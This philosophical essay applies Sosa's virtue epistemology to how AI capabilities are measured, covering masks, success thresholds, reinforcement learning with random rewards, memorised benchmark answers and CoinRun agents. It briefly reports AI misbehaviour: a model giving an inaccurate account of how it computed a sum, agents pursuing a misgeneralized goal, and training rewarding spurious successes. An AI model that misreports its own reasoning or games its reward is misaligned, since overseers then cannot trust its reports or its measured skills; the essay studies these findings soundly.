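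Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that the host of a disposition to perform tasks is always an agent together with its context. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a bulb socket. When properly connected, the three are disposed to light any bulb screwed into the socket, but no single part or pair of parts has that disposition. Similarly, they argue, the disposition to perform tasks cannot belong to the agent alone, because an agent's performance falls steeply outside the contexts that suit it.

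Sosa's division weakens this argument. An archer can't hit anything without a bow, but losing it doesn't undo her training. Barack and Jaegle may be right that a complete competence involves more than the agent, but the skill still belongs to the archer. Likewise, a network's weights might be the basis of a skill at writing correct commands for a booking website, although the network can't book a flight without its tools.

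Experiments can help to show what each part contributes. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, defines a model's capability at a task *X* as

Cap(*X*; *a*) = P(*X* = 1 | do(*A* = *a*))

This is the probability of success when the experimenter puts the results of the preliminary steps into state *a*. The experimenter can supply correct results, supply false ones, or let the model work them out. Suppose a model has to read two figures off a chart and add them, and it succeeds 40% of the time unaided and 95% of the time when given the right figures. It can evidently add but has trouble reading charts.

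The same approach helps with the bank agents. Mistral Large did better with Claude Sonnet 5's store of rules, so the store must have contributed something that did not come from Mistral Large's weights. Yet a store of rules cannot serve a customer by itself. We could call it part of the model's situation, like a manual on a clerk's desk, or part of a larger host. Under Harding and Sharadin's rule, the second description is better if the store always accompanies the model. Either is acceptable as long as we don't credit the weights alone with a success rate measured with the store attached.

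### A substitute for trying

Philosophers have long analysed abilities with a conditional: someone can do something if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin keep the conditional but replace trying with a condition on the model's output. On their account, a model can do something if there are background conditions under which, across queries, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained as directed at doing that thing.

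They offer a behavioural test of whether an output is directed at a task. The output should change when the input is altered in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. Now suppose the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The model again answers "57", but changing 23 to 24 makes no difference, so the output was not directed at addition.

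To evaluate a model, a tester runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail this test, and counts the successes among the rest. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions. Without the discarding, a tester could find a prompt that contains the answers and credit the model with an ability when it had only copied them. But if the tester discards nearly everything, the few remaining outputs are weak evidence of a general ability.

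Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the behavioural test has limits. It can't distinguish between two abilities that would produce the same outputs in every condition. For a task like translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant changes to try. They suggest that testers may sometimes have to examine the computation inside the network. They also use "trying" in a deliberately thin sense, which leaves open whether a network has aims of its own.

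Their account has difficulty with a model whose refusal training worked so well that no prompt could make it produce hate speech. Most people would say it had lost the ability. But the conditional may still be true, since the model might well succeed if it attempted hate speech. One remedy they consider is to require that the attempt be practically available to the model, which they measure by the probability of the relevant outputs.

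The answer is different under Sosa's division. A sleeping driver can't try to drive either, but she still has her skill. Whether the refusing model still has its skill depends on what remains in the weights. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if a very small amount of further training brings a behaviour back, this is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability.

The two accounts also differ over which conditions count. Harding and Sharadin accept any background conditions in which the model achieves what its output is directed at, even if nobody would think of writing the prompt. Sosa accepts only conditions that people have selected as appropriate. The wider standard is sensible for someone worried about misuse, because an attacker may search for the strange prompt, while Sosa's is more useful to a company choosing software for its accounts department.

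### Failures that leave a competence intact

Performance is what someone or something does on a particular occasion, and it can fall short of competence. Linguists and psychologists have used this distinction since Noam Chomsky drew it for language in the 1960s. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may fail to do so in a dim room, and philosophers who study dispositions would call the dim light a mask.

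Consider a base model before any post-training. A tester gives it mathematical problems and a program marks the answers, looking for a number in a box at the end. The model does badly. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model often reaches the right number but doesn't put it in a box, so the program misses it.
- The model starts well but drifts into other text, such as another exam question, before it reaches an answer.
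- The model cannot do the mathematics.

If the program missed correct answers, strictly speaking there was no mask, because the model succeeded and the marking was wrong. Drifting into other text is a true mask, because it stops the model from finishing work it could have finished. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against concluding from a single failed item that a model lacks a capability, because the cause may be ambiguous wording, a chance error in generation or a fault in extracting the answer. It looks instead for a stable pattern across groups of similar items.

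A tester can check for a mask by adding a few solved examples to the prompt that show the format without helping with the mathematics. A large improvement would suggest that the model already had the competence. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct adjustment of the network's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. It counts a capability as present only if average performance over a range of prompts is above a threshold. A model that succeeds with one special prompt and fails with all the others would therefore have the ability on Harding and Sharadin's account, but its capability would be at most latent by the paper's criterion.

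Masks can also make comparisons between models unfair, because the same prompt may suit one model better than another. Harding and Sharadin credit the psychologist Chaz Firestone with making the same point about comparisons between humans and machines. They recommend testing each model in the conditions where it does best.

Whether something masks an ability depends on what is supposed to have the ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that intercepts every harmful output before a user can see it. The filter masks the model's ability to produce harmful outputs, as packing masks a glass's fragility, so the model keeps the ability. But the system made up of the model and the filter lacks it, because the filter is part of that system.

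A defender of a weak model can always excuse its failures this way, by supposing that some undiscovered prompt would reveal its competence. The claim that something masked a competence therefore needs evidence that the model succeeds once the supposed mask is gone.

### By what standard?

Counting successes presupposes a standard of success. Jakob Ohlhorst, in *Virtues for AI*, proposes a way of sorting such standards. He uses "virtue" in the old sense of an excellent disposition, in which sharpness is a virtue of a knife, and he classifies virtues in three ways:

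- Domain is the field in which the disposition is excellent, which may be moral, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), aesthetic or practical.
- Norm is what makes it excellent. It might produce something valuable, such as truth or a community's harmony, or it might be a matter of the agent's own capacities working well.
- Mode is how it achieves this. A reliabilist virtue dependably delivers good results, whereas a responsibilist virtue involves good motivation.

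Ohlhorst finds that large language models have at best a practical, reliabilist virtue at producing plausible text and translations, and that the image generator Midjourney has an aesthetic one because it dependably makes pleasing pictures. He compares these virtues to a knife's rather than a knight's, because they serve narrow purposes and the models cannot develop them on their own.

Ohlhorst considers Sosa's theory the best fit for neural networks. It doesn't require good motivation, and it allows for auxiliary competences, which put other competences in a position to work. Curiosity, for example, may lead someone up a mountain from which she can see more. His AI example is a plugin that made ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia before giving them. He treats this as a virtue of the whole system, so he too is willing to count tools as part of the host.

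Ohlhorst holds that a system excellently suited to classifying minerals would have that virtue even if nobody ever thought of using it that way. This seems to depart from Sosa, if competences depend on what communities value. But Sosa could say that people do value classifying minerals, and that this is enough to make the unused disposition a competence.

### How often is often enough?

Buhr and colleagues point out that competences, unlike dispositions in general, have a threshold. Their example is an archer who hits the bull's-eye on half his shots, which most people would call a competence. Low success rates are harder to judge in networks because a computer can easily repeat an attempt.

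If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent sample, the probability that at least one of *k* samples is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 10%, the probability of at least one right answer in 64 samples is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%.

| Success rate per sample | At least one success in 64 | At least one success in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 64% |
| 1% | 47% | over 99.9% |
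| 10% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the 10% model produces its 64 answers and about six are right. A user who picks one at random still has a 10% chance of getting a right answer. But if the task is to write code, a test program can try all 64 and keep one that works. The model and the test program together then succeed almost every time, but that reliability belongs to the combination, since the model alone still succeeds one time in ten.

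Sometimes a simple vote among the model's own answers is enough to select the right one. This works if the 58 or so wrong answers are nearly all different from one another, because the right answer will then be the most common, but it fails if the model makes the same mistake in 30% of its samples, because that mistake will be the most common answer.

A 10% success rate may be a modest competence, depending on the task. It would be worse than guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options, but could be impressive on a problem that calls for a long proof. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets one threshold near zero, below which a problem is effectively impossible for a model, and a higher one for reliable solvability, which is meant to exclude "lucky guesses". But a success rate alone can't exclude them, because luck also depends on how the model reached the answer.

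Averages over many problems can also mislead. A model that scores 10% on a test may solve each problem in a tenth of its samples, or it may always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest. If a problem counts as solved when any of 64 samples is correct, the first kind of model would score about 99.9% and the second would still score 10%.

### Does reinforcement learning add skill?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. It tests them on mathematics, programming and problems that include images, and counts a problem as solved if any of *k* samples is right.

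With one sample per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of samples, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 samples. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on single samples from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 samples.

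Lucky guesses could have produced this result. Answers in the American AIME competition, one of the tests used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. As the table shows, 1,024 such guesses have a 64% chance of including at least one correct answer. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of samples. On a set of school-level problems, the base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME problems, the figures were five of six and four of six, excluding one unclear case. The programming results support the same conclusion, since code is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by chance.

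These checks count against Ohlhorst's claim that machine learning models solve problems only by luck or because the answer features strongly enough in the training data. At least some of the models' rare successes came through sound reasoning, although sound reasoning can also be memorised.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing abilities show more often without adding new ones. They also found that base models tended to assign high probability to the trained models' solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did increase the range of problems the model could solve.

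If they are right, reinforcement learning mostly helps a model use skills it already has, as sobering up does for a person. But Sosa defines competences by reliability, so a model could gain one even if its base model would have found every solution in 1,024 attempts. A beginner at archery hits the bull's-eye now and then, and after years of practice she hits it nine times in ten. She might have made any one of those shots as a beginner, yet practice clearly gave her a skill.

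The comparison isn't perfect, because the beginner's hits are flukes and many of the base model's successes followed from valid reasoning. If the base model's other samples usually failed because they drifted into irrelevant text, training removed a mask from a skill the model already had, whereas if they usually failed because of bad reasoning, training improved the skill. Both probably happened, and we can't tell in what proportion by counting correct answers.

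Later work disputes the general conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) maintains that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model when it follows a curriculum that matches the difficulty of problems to the stage of training. This might plausibly work because a model gets no reward for a hard problem it never solves, but progress on easier problems may enable it to solve the hard one.

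Small improvements in single steps can also produce a large improvement in the whole task. Suppose a solution needs 50 steps in a row, and a model gets each one right with probability 0.8. It will complete the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.98, it will succeed 36% of the time. A problem that the model would almost certainly have missed in 1,024 attempts is now one that it solves regularly. In a sense, the training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take, but it is hard to see what more a new competence would require.

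### A language model in a robot's body

In an imaginary borderline case, a tester gives a general-purpose language model control of a simulated humanoid and sets it ten tasks, with ten attempts at each. The model succeeds in 60 of the 100 attempts.

Random commands would very probably do much worse, so the model evidently has some relevant disposition. Whether 60% is reliable enough depends on the purpose. A robot that failed four times in ten would be too unreliable to carry hot soup to a patient, but a much lower success rate might satisfy a researcher who wants to know whether a language model can control a body at all. The host is presumably the model together with the software that turns its outputs into movements, and a different interface might give a different score.

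The total also doesn't show how the successes were distributed. The model might succeed about six times in ten at every task, in which case it would have a borderline competence at controlling the humanoid. Or it might succeed nearly always at six tasks and hardly ever at the other four. It would then have six fairly clear competences and lack four others, and the 60% figure would not describe its reliability at any of them.

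## Correct outputs that do not manifest the relevant competence

Everything a network outputs manifests some disposition, because the weights and the input together fix how probable each output is. But Sosa requires a success to manifest the competence that the aim calls for. If someone wants to know the capital of Germany, that competence is remembering it. If a teacher sets a problem to test a pupil's algebra, and the pupil remembers the answer from last year's paper, her correct answer manifests her memory and no skill at algebra.

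Another pupil might choose the longest option in a multiple-choice test, having noticed that it is usually right. This is a shortcut, a rule based on a feature that tends to accompany the right answer. A third might pick an option at random and be lucky.

These pupils differ from the archer whose arrow was blown off course by one gust and back by another. She exercised the right competence, but the gusts interfered between her release and the hit, so her shot was adroit but not apt. The pupils used no skill at algebra, so their answers are not even adroit as algebra. Memory and shortcuts can also be very reliable, whereas the archer's hit was a fluke. The random pick was a fluke too, but it involved no competence that anything could interfere with.

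A network can also have the archer's problem. Suppose a model uses a sound method on a long sum, writes a number that is too low by 2 in the third line, and makes an unrelated slip in the sixth line that adds the 2 back. It was exercising its competence, but the answer is right only because the slips cancelled. Such cases are probably rare, while memorised answers and shortcuts are common enough that researchers have studied them in detail.

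### Two ways of adding modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 past a full turn.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them for 40,000 passes and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, so it had memorised the training answers. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

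The researchers then worked out the network's new method from its weights. It turns each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles, and a full turn takes care of the "modulo 113". It does this at five frequencies, *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52:

1. It converts the inputs *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of *w*ₖ*a* and *w*ₖ*b*.
2. It combines them using the identity cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*), and the matching identity for sines.
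3. It gives every candidate answer *c* a score, and the highest score wins:

score(*c*) ≈ Σₖ *α*ₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The *α*ₖ are positive weightings. When *c* is the right answer, every cosine equals 1. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. For example, at *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high gets a cosine of 0.998. But the other four frequencies give that answer lower cosines, and if all five are weighted equally, it scores about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

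This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies worsened the network's performance, while removing everything else improved it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the network as a case study in how training produces algorithms.

The researchers also tracked the change from one method to the other by removing the five frequencies at intervals and measuring how well the network still did on its training pairs. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the removal did more and more damage, although the intact network got those pairs right throughout. If 100 and 50 were a training pair, the network would have answered 37 from memory early on and by trigonometry later, and nobody could have told which method it used from the answer alone. In between, both methods contributed, so the success may have manifested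 each of them in part.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models are much harder to analyze, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, 5. Together they give 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools (add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens), which is not what happened inside it.

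The answer 95 still seems to manifest a competence at addition. The method is unusual, but it isn't limited to one remembered sum, and people also rely on memory for 6 + 9. The model's explanation is a separate output with a different aim. It manifests a competence at producing the sort of explanation people give, not at reporting how the network works. A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence about which competence its answer manifested. Reasoning that a model writes out before answering is somewhat better evidence, because the later tokens depend on the earlier ones.

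Even an account that a model forms before acting, and that guides its actions, can be wrong. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, studied a language model playing games whose rules it had to discover. In one game, a goal opens only when a key matches it, and stepping on a white plus turns the key. The model stepped on the plus, thought it had collected it, and went to the goal, which opened because the key now matched. Reaching the goal manifested some competence at finding a route. But the model's expectation that the goal would open was correct by luck, as a belief based on a stopped clock can be. The model corrected its mistake about the plus only later.

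### Agents that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

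The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. To test whether they were heading for the wall that the coin used to be next to, the researchers made that wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

When an agent reached the coin in training, its success manifested a real and fairly impressive competence at getting to the right-hand end, rather than at reaching the coin. This makes the agent different from a beginner who hits the bull's-eye by luck with his eyes shut.

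Counting coins would not have made this obvious. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. The baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's result need not reflect even a mediocre competence at finding coins, since the small difference could come from its being better at staying alive.

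Changing the training levels largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. In the original levels, the coin was always at the end, so "go right" and "go to the coin" earned the same rewards.

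### Changing the names and numbers

Testers can check language models in the same way that moving the coin checked these agents, by altering problems that the models may have seen in training. They often start with GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school word problems. If they change the numbers in a problem, anyone who can work out the original should also be able to solve the new version, whereas a remembered answer will be wrong.

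The best-known test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, changed the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems to make 50 variants of each. *GSM-Symbolic* reports that 25 models did consistently worse on the variants, and concludes that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Other alterations have had larger effects. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that adding a single clause that only seems relevant has cut accuracy by up to 65%, and that reordering the premises of deductive problems has cut it by over 30%.

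The conclusion drawn from GSM-Symbolic was too strong. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. A set of 100 original problems gives only a rough baseline. A model that can solve 80% of such problems will often score anywhere between 72% and 88% on a sample that small. Failing to find a significant drop doesn't show that there was none, but it undermines a claim about all language models.

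In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in math problems while avoiding large numbers and keeping the required calculation the same. They tested the newer models DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS. Accuracy fell by between 12 and 26 percentage points on altered GSM8K problems, but mostly stayed near or above 98% on two sets of simpler problems. Part of the fall may come from how they chose the problems, since they altered only ones that a model had already answered correctly. A model that solves each problem nine times in ten will fail about a tenth of those on a second attempt, even if the problems are unchanged.

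A comparison in *MemoReason* (2026) is more informative about memory. *MemoReason* replaced the names in documents with fictitious ones and asked models questions that required reasoning about the documents. All nine models did significantly worse when the replacement changed the right answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. The loss of a familiar answer therefore seems to have mattered more than the unfamiliar names, even though the models were supposed to reason from the documents.

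In most of these tests, the models still got most of the altered problems right, which remembered answers cannot explain. Many models therefore probably have a competence at such problems, and memory probably also contributes to their scores on familiar ones. These tests measure how a model tends to behave, so they can't show whether a particular correct answer came from memory.

### Rewarding lucky guesses

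Training can reward a success that manifests no relevant competence, because the program that gives the reward usually checks only the final answer. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) analyses this problem for multiple-choice questions. The probability of rewarding an answer reached by faulty reasoning is

P(faulty reasoning) × P(right option | faulty reasoning)

Suppose a model's reasoning is faulty in 40% of its attempts at multiple-choice questions, and in those cases it picks an option at random. With four options, 10% of all its attempts will earn a reward despite faulty reasoning. With ten options, 4% will. A model may also prefer certain options for bad reasons, which can raise or lower these percentages.

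Rewards of this kind still carry some information, since sound reasoning earns them more often. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used rewards without even this information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
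|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's own samples | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. But coin-toss rewards mostly failed to help models from two other families, Llama and OLMo.

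Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often wrote computer code in its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they did not. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. On this view, training made a useful habit more frequent.

The proposed explanation for the effect is clipping, which limits how far one update in the training method can raise a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token with probability 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the cap never affects it. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping limits increases more for unlikely tokens, so the model does more of what it already tended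 to do.

### Were the answers already in the training data?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model had been trained on the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

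In one example, a related Qwen model received only the words "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". It supplied the rest of the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and reasoned coherently to the correct answer, 7. Yue and colleagues read models' reasoning to rule out lucky guesses, but this example shows that doing so cannot by itself rule out memorization.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Rewarding accurate answers steadily improved the Qwen model's performance on these problems, but random rewards did not reliably improve it. They also found that some of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only made up for the standard chat format, which had lowered the untrained model's score.

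In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memory inside the network by copying internal activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and checking where this restored correct answers. The results suggested that the network retrieves remembered answers in layers 18 to 20. They could also raise or lower performance on the leaked problems by turning particular units up or down, while general reasoning stayed intact. They counted any problem the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which partly assumes what they wanted to show. Still, this kind of intervention comes closer than any test score to showing what a given success manifests.

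Memory may not be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything useful. They suggest that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it produces fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated problems to test versions of an OLMo model saved at different stages of its training. They trained two of these versions on the same sample answers and random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen data. With answers sampled from the earlier version, the later version's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, while the earlier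 version never ended above 9.5%. Because the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must lie in the models.

The 80% is the best of 16 runs, and the average gain was only 4.5 points. But choosing the best of 16 runs supplies at most four bits of information about which answers are correct, far too little to teach a model arithmetic. The later version must already have been close to having the competence, and random changes happened to bring it out in a few runs. Mao and colleagues call this a dormant capability.

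*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the dispute unresolved, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. Each explanation could be right about different cases. For the Qwen model on MATH-500, the truncated problems are strong evidence that many of the new successes manifest memory. For the OLMo model's best runs on new problems, the successes more plausibly manifest a previously masked competence at arithmetic. In the revised summary of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues now accept that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect improved capability.

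### Knowledge that comes from virtue

The difference between a correct answer and a competent one also matters for whether a language model knows anything, since Sosa takes knowledge to be belief whose truth manifests competence. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. One draws on Linda Zagzebski, who, like Sosa, explains knowledge by intellectual virtue. On their version, a model knows that *p* if and only if:

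- *p* is true;
- the model believes *p*, meaning that it gives *p* high confidence compared with the alternatives;
- the cause of this belief is "motivated only by truthfulness".

In a survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with the virtue definition. Only 11% of the philosophers thought that language models currently know things, compared with 34% of the computer scientists.

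As stated, the definition is too weak. Fierro and colleagues retell a case of Zagzebski's in which a conscientious judge finds a man guilty on fabricated evidence. The evidence would have convicted the wrong man, but someone has secretly swapped the accused for the real killer. The judge's belief that the man before him is guilty is true, and only a concern for the truth led him to it, so he meets all three conditions. Yet he was right by luck, just as the archer was when the second gust cancelled the first. Zagzebski excludes such cases by requiring that the judge succeed because of his virtue, which the three conditions do not require. Sosa's requirement that the truth of the belief manifest competence would supply the missing requirement.

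The definition may also be too strong, because it's unclear what it would mean for a network's belief to have a motive. The tests Fierro and colleagues suggest are mostly about causes. A tester could trace an answer to reliable training data, or look inside the network to tell whether it recalled a fact or guessed it. These tests fit Sosa's account better than the definition's wording about motives does.

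Whether recalling an answer manifests the relevant competence depends on the aim. Finding that a model recalled the capital of Germany from reliable data would support the claim that it knows the capital, but finding that it recalled the answer to a problem meant to test mathematical reasoning in the same way would count against crediting it with that reasoning.

### Is a reliable shortcut a competence?

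Someone might object that a shortcut like running right should count as a competence at getting coins. Sosa defines competences by reliability, and in levels where the coin is always at the end, running right is a very reliable way to get it.

Competence is relative to an aim and a situation, and we have to fix both before counting successes. Otherwise we could turn any success into a competence by narrowing the situation until the performer always succeeds. A clock that stopped at ten past four, for example, is always right at ten past four. If people only wanted coins from levels where the coin is at the right end, an agent that ran right would have all the competence they cared about. But Langosco and colleagues wanted agents that would get the coin wherever it was, and their agents lacked that competence.

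The same reply works for leaked test problems. A model that has memorised MATH-500 is reliable on those 500 problems, but hardly anyone wants the answers for their own sake. People use the problems to find out how a model will do on other problems.

Whether a network is competent can depend on the aim as well as the situation. Suppose a network had memorised all 12,769 sums modulo 113. In every situation that could arise, it would be as reliable as the network that used trigonometry. If the aim is only to give the right sum, both networks seem competent, as does a child who knows her times tables by heart, but only the network that used trigonometry is competent if the aim is to work the sum out. Someone has to decide which aim matters, and for a pocket calculator it would usually be giving the right sum.

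Sometimes a shortcut is reliable because of someone else's competence. A network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays might instead respond to a mark left by the machine in the emergency ward. Staff send the patients they suspect of having pneumonia to that machine, so the network is usually right within this hospital. Its success there manifests the staff's competence at recognising pneumonia, and its outputs give the doctors no information beyond what the ward already suspected. If the staff began sending patients to whichever machine was free, the network's accuracy would drop sharply, even though its weights and the patients' lungs were the same.

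## Judging when to attempt a task

An archer in a competition has to shoot at the target when her turn comes, but a hunter can decide not to shoot. Sosa uses a hunter called Diana to describe a higher grade of success than aptness. To reach it, a performer must succeed through competence and also choose well when to try. A language model has a similar choice if it can abstain from answering a question by saying it doesn't know.

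### Diana's shots

In *the virtue epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall, Sosa imagines Diana taking a long shot in the dark while drunk. She may be dexterous enough to hit the target in a way that manifests her skill, which makes the shot apt. But it was a bad shot to take, because it was very likely to miss.

This is hard to reconcile with Sosa's view that an archer who is drunk or in the dark lacks the complete competence to hit her target. A version in *Judgment and Agency* avoids the difficulty. Diana has drunk a lot of wine and shoots a rabbit in foggy twilight. She thinks she has little chance of hitting it, but she underestimates herself, and her shot is apt. Even so, she deserves no credit for deciding to shoot, since by her own estimate she should have held back.

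An apt performance is fully apt when it is guided by the performer's competent judgement that it would be apt. Diana therefore has to assess her skill, her shape and her situation. How much risk she may take depends on the hunt. She can try a difficult shot with a full quiver, but not with her last arrow if easier targets are likely to appear soon. Sosa thinks it makes no difference whether her family is starving, because that affects how much a hit matters, not how good the shot is as a hunter's shot. For the same reason, an assassin's shot can be fully apt even if the killing is wrong.

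Diana can also choose badly by holding back. Sosa describes her aim as making an attempt if and only if it would be apt, so she falls short if she passes up shots she would reliably have made. A hunter who shot only at targets a foot away would hardly ever miss, but her competence would be unimpressive.

### The reliable guesser

Sosa contrasts full aptness with the success of someone who is reliable without knowing it. A man taking an eye test reaches a line near the bottom of the chart where he can't tell whether a letter is an E or an F, and he thinks he is guessing. In fact he gets that line right year after year. His answers are apt, because they manifest the competence of his eyes, but not fully apt, because he doesn't know he is reliable.

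Another of Sosa's examples shows more clearly what the man lacks, even though he is always right. A basketball player shoots from just inside the range where he is reliable, without knowing where that range ends. His baskets may be apt, but he could easily have shot from a step further back, where he is not reliable. It is partly luck that he shot from a place where he was competent.

Sosa draws a matching distinction between two grades of knowledge. Animal knowledge is apt belief, and the man reading the chart has a form of it. Reflective knowledge also requires the believer to judge competently that the belief is apt. Sosa explains in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action* (2015) that this judgement can be quick and subconscious, just as a driver deep in conversation brakes intentionally at a red light. He thinks animal knowledge is enough for most of daily life, but that courtrooms and laboratories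 call for reflective knowledge.

Brogaard's *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility* gives an example of choosing whether to make a judgement. At dusk, someone can safely judge that the object ahead is a car. Judging that it is black is riskier, because dark blue looks black in that light, so she should suspend judgement about the colour.

Sosa also claims that judging differs from guessing because it aims at aptness. A quiz contestant who guesses is trying to be right, whereas someone who judges is trying to be right through competence. *A Simpler Model of Judgment* objects that this makes judging too sophisticated, since hardly anyone has the concept of aptness. Schechter, in *Aiming at Aptness*, worries that such an aim is too self-directed, and closer to a vice than a virtue. Both objections concern Sosa's account of the aim of judgment. Successes could still be better when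 a competent estimate of one's chances guides them, which is the part of the theory that researchers can test in a network.

### When the judgement has to come

In a footnote, Sosa says that a performer's awareness that her act would be apt need not come before the act. Buhr and colleagues object that this conflicts with his requirement that the awareness guide the act. They imagine a basketball player who takes a risky shot without reflecting, scores, and realises the next day that he had no better option. His realisation may be correct and competent, but it comes too late to make the shot fully apt.

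They are less sure about a judgement made during the act, and leave it to psychologists to explain how such a judgement could guide anything. In a long action, it may guide what comes next. Someone driving on ice, for example, keeps judging how fast she can safely go, and uses each judgement to decide what to do next. But each judgement still comes before the part of the drive that it guides.

Their other objection is that judging that a shot would be apt is also a performance, which can itself be lucky or poorly chosen. If that judgement has to be fully apt too, Diana needs a second judgement that the first would be apt, then a third about the second, and so on forever.

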